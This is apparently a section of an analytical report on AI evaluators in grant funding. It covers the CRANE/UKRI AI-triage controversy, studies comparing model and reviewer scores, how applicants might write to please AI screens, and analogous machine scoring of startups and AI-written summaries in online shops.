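If a funder screens grant proposals with AI, the AI's judgment can change which research gets done even when nobody publishes a score, because a rejected proposal may never become a project. A preprint that misses "The 1%", by contrast, stays online for anyone to read.

CRANE, a British network of cybersecurity researchers, is funded by a research council within UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funder. In its June 2026 call for proposals, CRANE (2026) offered about £580,000 for pilot projects, with up to £50,000 for each. It told applicants that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment of proposals", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that a panel would make the final ranking decisions.

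In September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half of the proposals before any person read them. The call's research topics included how people working with AI can "avoid automation bias and maintain meaningful human control". CRANE had warned applicants about AI, but they could reasonably have expected a person to look at every proposal. Academics objected, and ten days later Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE would review all the applications again.

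The second review could also show CRANE what human reviewers think of the proposals its AI rejected, provided the reviewers don't know which ones those were. This would be useful because funders seldom learn anything more about proposals they have rejected. One call is too small to settle much, though. If CRANE funds 12 projects and the AI's choices were no better than chance, about six should come from the rejected half. Even if only three did, that could be luck, since chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time.

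### How well AI scores match reviewers' scores

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models on 2,267 proposals from four UKRI calls in 2023. All six were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run offline. UKRI required this because the proposals were confidential.

The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored each proposal ten times with differently worded instructions. Its average scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Given two proposals, it would pick the reviewers' preferred one 57% to 61% of the time.

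Human reviewers didn't agree much either. The average correlation was 0.24 between two reviewers of the same proposal and 0.19 between the model and a single reviewer. By this measure, the model was a slightly below-average reviewer.

The model did much worse against the panel members who scored the shortlisted proposals. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.38 with each other but only 0.14 with the model's. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that panel members may interpret the scale more consistently. But the panel members had seen the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own. As in Morris and Shin's model, a shared signal brings people's judgments closer together, so some of the agreement may come from following the same reviews. If a funder showed its panel an AI score, the members might agree more for the same reason, and the process would look more reliable than it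 was.

These figures don't set a limit on what AI can do, because the models were small, well behind the best available by late 2026, and saw only two sections of each proposal. Disagreement among the reviewers also lowers the correlation that any evaluator can reach. With three reviewers per proposal, even a perfect measure of what they have in common would correlate at only about 0.7 with their average score.

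*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), an earlier test on Swedish medical fellowship proposals from 1994, had similar results. The models' average correlation with expert scores was 0.22. The highest, 0.33, came from giving Gemma only the titles and summaries. Thelwall and colleagues report that it fell to 0.24 with the full text, though with only 142 proposals, that difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a funder that wanted the most accurate scores would give the model only the title and summary, and applicants would need to polish only a few paragraphs to raise their scores.

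### Rejecting a tenth or rejecting half

The harm from an inaccurate screen depends on how many proposals it removes. The table shows how many of the best proposals a funder would lose, where "best" means the top tenth by average reviewer score. The losses are calculated assuming that scores follow a bell curve. The figure for a human is an estimate for one extra reviewer, based on how well the UKRI reviewers agreed.

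| Who screens the proposals | Best proposals lost when the funder rejects the lowest tenth | Best proposals lost when it rejects the lowest half |
|---|---|---|
| AI with a correlation of 0.26 | 3.5% | 31% |
| One human reviewer | 2% | 25% |
| A lottery | 10% | 50% |

A funder could tolerably use an AI this accurate to discard the weakest tenth of proposals, but using it to discard half would lose almost a third of the best ones. CRANE's tool may have been more or less accurate. A single human reviewer would do only a little better, which is one reason funders normally combine several.

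Thelwall and colleagues suggest using AI to help identify the weakest proposals for quick rejection. They cite the Spanish foundation La Caixa, where language models flag proposals that are unlikely to succeed and people quickly check them before rejection. The check protects good proposals and gives the funder a regular count of the AI's mistakes. That count could be too low if the people checking know that the AI has flagged a proposal and defer to its judgment.

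### What applicants could gain by writing for the AI

Applicants wrote nearly all of the proposals in these tests for human reviewers. Thelwall and colleagues warn that applicants may start writing for AI instead. Their data suggest that this could improve a proposal's ranking considerably, because the AI scores were so close together that a small gain could move it past many others. On a scale from 1 to 6, the best model's average scores had a typical standard deviation of about 0.3 points, compared with 0.8 for the reviewers' averages.

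In the experiments on research papers, one automatic rewrite raised scores by roughly a quarter to half a point on a ten-point scale, equivalent to 0.14 to 0.28 points on a six-point scale. If proposals responded similarly, a rewrite would lift an average proposal above 68% to 82% of the others, assuming the others weren't rewritten. A screen that rejected the lower half would then mostly remove applicants who hadn't rewritten their proposals. This extrapolates from papers to proposals and from one set of models to another, but a funder could check it by rewriting some old proposals and scoring them again.

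CRANE's applicants had the means to try this. The call came out more than six weeks before the deadline, listed all seven assessment criteria, and allowed applicants to use AI tools. An applicant could have given a chatbot the criteria and a draft, then revised the draft until the chatbot rated it highly. Some of those revisions would have improved the plan. For instance, CRANE asked for a realistic timetable and a clear account of risks, and writing either one can make an applicant notice a real problem.

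Applicants already use AI heavily for a different reason: it makes applying easier. Applications to 12 funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). With that rise, a funder that used to support 20% of applicants would now support about 13% if it gave the same number of grants. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, points out that tighter finances have also increased competition, so AI may not explain the whole rise.

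A large number of applications gives funders a reason to screen with AI. If AI screening then encouraged applicants to send in more machine-polished proposals, each side's use of AI would increase the other's, as in Liu and colleagues' game between authors and reviewers. The growth in applications is evidence of the pressure on funders, but it is little evidence that AI screening encourages such proposals, because applicants would have used AI to save time even if every reviewer were human.

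At CRANE, the AI's judgment had an effect because the funder acted on it. It is plausible that applicants also adapt to an AI screen, but this is harder to observe because the evidence would be in drafts that funders don't see. Screening models might also be retrained on past grants, which could affect which topics get studied at all.

### New ideas and neglected topics

An AI screen can agree moderately well with reviewers overall and still reject a particular kind of good proposal. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Machado of 139 Austrian grant proposals. Human selectors were more likely to choose proposals that people had rated as more novel, but OpenAI's GPT-4o was not. The sample is small, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2016 experiment in which human evaluators, assigned to proposals at random, gave lower scores to highly novel ones.

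If a funder did adopt a screen with no preference for novelty, applicants who noticed would have less reason to take risks. A safe proposal would have the same chance of passing the screen and would usually be easier to write. The funder might not notice the change, because the projects it supported would mostly succeed. CRANE's call welcomed "speculative and adventurous proposals", but each one was also scored on whether its plan was realistic. A screen that judged only realism well would favor cautious work.

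A preference for projects that are ready to start can also sustain itself. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare two researchers. One wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers, and has no dataset, no agreed measure of success and no partner in the news industry. The other plans to study a widely used English-language system and already has data and early results. A panel could reasonably call the second project more feasible. But if panels keep choosing the readier project, the language with few speakers stays neglected because researchers neglected it before.

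Their argument applies to human panels too. AI could make the problem worse if a funder trained its evaluator on the results of past grants. The data would include many successful projects on well-studied topics and few projects of any kind on neglected ones. The evaluator would learn to predict success for proposals on well-studied topics, the funder would support more of them, and the next round of training data would seem to confirm the prediction. Human reviewers can notice that nobody has studied a topic and count that in its favor.

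### What UKRI and the European Research Council allow

About two weeks before the news about CRANE broke, UKRI announced eight changes to how it assesses grants, starting in October 2026. It wants to cut processing times by at least half by 2031. UKRI staff will test an initial triage that lets them reject applications themselves, and more applicants will review each other's proposals. UKRI is also exploring AI-assisted assessment, starting with a trial that compares an AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made.

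The European Research Council (ERC), which funds research across Europe, prohibits its reviewers from using AI to judge proposals. Its guidelines, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), are based on confidentiality and on what they call non-delegation, which means reviewers must understand and evaluate each proposal themselves. Reviewers may not use AI to judge a proposal's novelty, draft a review, or summarize a proposal as a substitute for reading it in full, even if the model runs on their own computer and no data leave it. They may use AI to polish their language or look up background on a topic.

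Despite this contrast, the two funders have similar rules for individual reviewers. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, the policy in force in July 2026, also lets reviewers and panel members use generative AI only to refine their language. They may not enter any part of an application into it. UKRI differs in that it is considering whether to run an AI evaluator itself.

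CRANE's screening is hard to reconcile with that policy, especially as CRANE promised in its call document that its process norms would be "broadly consistent" with those of its parent council. The Innovation and Research Caucus' earlier *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025) recommends AI for administrative stages such as pre-screening and classifying applications, and advises against using it for peer review or final funding decisions. This leaves unclear whether a pre-screening tool may reject proposals without a human check, since such a rejection is a final decision.

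A ban also doesn't guarantee that reviewers will avoid AI, as ICML's survey of its reviewers showed. It doesn't stop applicants from adapting either, because they only have to believe that an AI will judge them, as in the experiments on the AI assessment effect.

UKRI's trial on past applications is a cautious way to start, since no applicant can lose a grant because of it. But it will measure agreement with earlier decisions, so an AI that reproduced the panels' mistakes would score well. It also can't measure performativity, because the applicants weren't tailoring their applications to this evaluator. UKRI could learn more by repeating the comparison on applications written after it announced that AI might help assess them. A fall in agreement would suggest that applicants had adapted, although a change in the topics or the applicants could also cause one.

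Some of UKRI's other changes will affect how much applicants gain from gaming. The funder plans to interview applicants for some higher-risk awards, and its policy forbids them to use generative AI in the interviews. Faking a polished proposal and faking a good interview take different skills, and Kleinberg and Raghavan's model supports this kind of combination. Larger and longer grants may increase the gain from gaming. Salmon notes that they mean fewer competitions but raise the stakes of each application, and higher stakes make scores less informative in Frankel and Kartik's model.

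UKRI also plans to make more use of limits on how many applications a university can submit. One recent call allowed each organization to lead only one application. Universities then have to choose among their own researchers, and Salmon quotes an earlier review of peer review that found they may do this less rigorously than a funder would. Universities would be tempted to use an AI reviewer to save time, and the funder would have no record of the proposals the AI rejected.

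Funders will wait a long time to learn whether any of these methods choose better research. CRANE's pilot projects run for up to nine months, and grant holders then answer questions about their impact every year for up to five years. Even then, the results can mislead, as Thelwall and colleagues point out. A good idea for a vaccine, for example, may fail because of unforeseeable side effects.

### Startup predictions for subscribers

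Investors can buy machine predictions about startups. The data firm PitchBook estimates the chance that a startup will be acquired or go public. Crunchbase predicts funding rounds, and CB Insights sells a general rating of private companies called the Mosaic score. These are public signals even when only subscribers can see them, because the subscribers include people who decide which startups to fund.

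An accuracy figure for such a prediction means little without the base rate. If 15% of the startups in a database raise money in a given year, a program that always predicts "no" will be right 85% of the time. It is more useful to know how often a program's "yes" predictions are right and what share of the companies that raise money it misses.

It also matters whether the accuracy figure comes from before or after investors could see the predictions. Suppose that, of the startups a model rates as likely to raise money, 60% do so in old data and 70% do so once the firm is selling its predictions. The model may have improved, funding may have become easier to get, or subscribers may have given more meetings to startups with high ratings. Withholding a random share of the predictions from subscribers would separate the last explanation from the others.

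There is better evidence that data tools change what investors fund. The finance researcher Maxime Bonelli found that after venture capital firms adopted data technologies to screen startups, they invested more in startups whose businesses resembled those of earlier companies. The firms became better at picking startups that survived and raised more money, but those startups were less likely to become very large successes. This is a serious drawback in venture capital, where a few huge successes often pay for all the failures. Machado's result for grants is similar, since in both cases software that learned from the past did little to help unfamiliar ideas.

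Bonelli's study examines investors adopting a technology, which differs from a data firm publishing a score. An investor with a private model can change its portfolio without affecting anyone else's opinion of a startup. When many investors subscribe to the same prediction, they share its errors, a problem known as monoculture. Founders could also respond to a published score, for instance by announcing partnerships or posting job advertisements if they think the data firm counts them. Some of this would be gaming, but hiring because the company is growing would not.

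It takes a long time to get an independent measure of a startup's quality. Funding rounds come soonest, but the AI evaluators' predictions can influence them. Acquisitions and stock-market listings usually take many years and depend partly on earlier funding.

### AI recommendations in shops

Online shops now put AI-written summaries above customer reviews, and shoppers can ask an AI assistant what to buy. Both can affect sales without giving a numerical score. If a summary mentions a phone case's weak hinge, for example, even shoppers who would never have read the original review learn to worry about it.

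The feedback can be quick. Suppose ten of a case's 200 reviews complain about the hinge and the summary mentions it. Some buyers will go elsewhere, while others will check the hinge as soon as the case arrives and mention it in their own reviews. The next summary will have more complaints to draw on, even though the hinge is no worse. This doesn't require retraining the AI model, because the summary changes whenever its source reviews do.

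The mock-shop experiments with AI shopping agents make both the audience route and the seller route plausible, but they included no human customers and no competition between sellers over time. A real shop could measure the effect on customers by showing a summary to a random half of visitors. It could test whether sellers respond by introducing summaries in some product categories before others and tracking how often sellers edit their pages.

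Shops can check quality faster than funders or investors can. If an AI assistant keeps recommending a phone case that breaks, customers can return it within weeks, long before a funder could learn whether it had rejected the wrong proposal. Return rates partly depend on the AI, because its summary of a product changes who buys it and what they expect. But a shop can compare the return rates of customers who saw the summary and customers who didn't.
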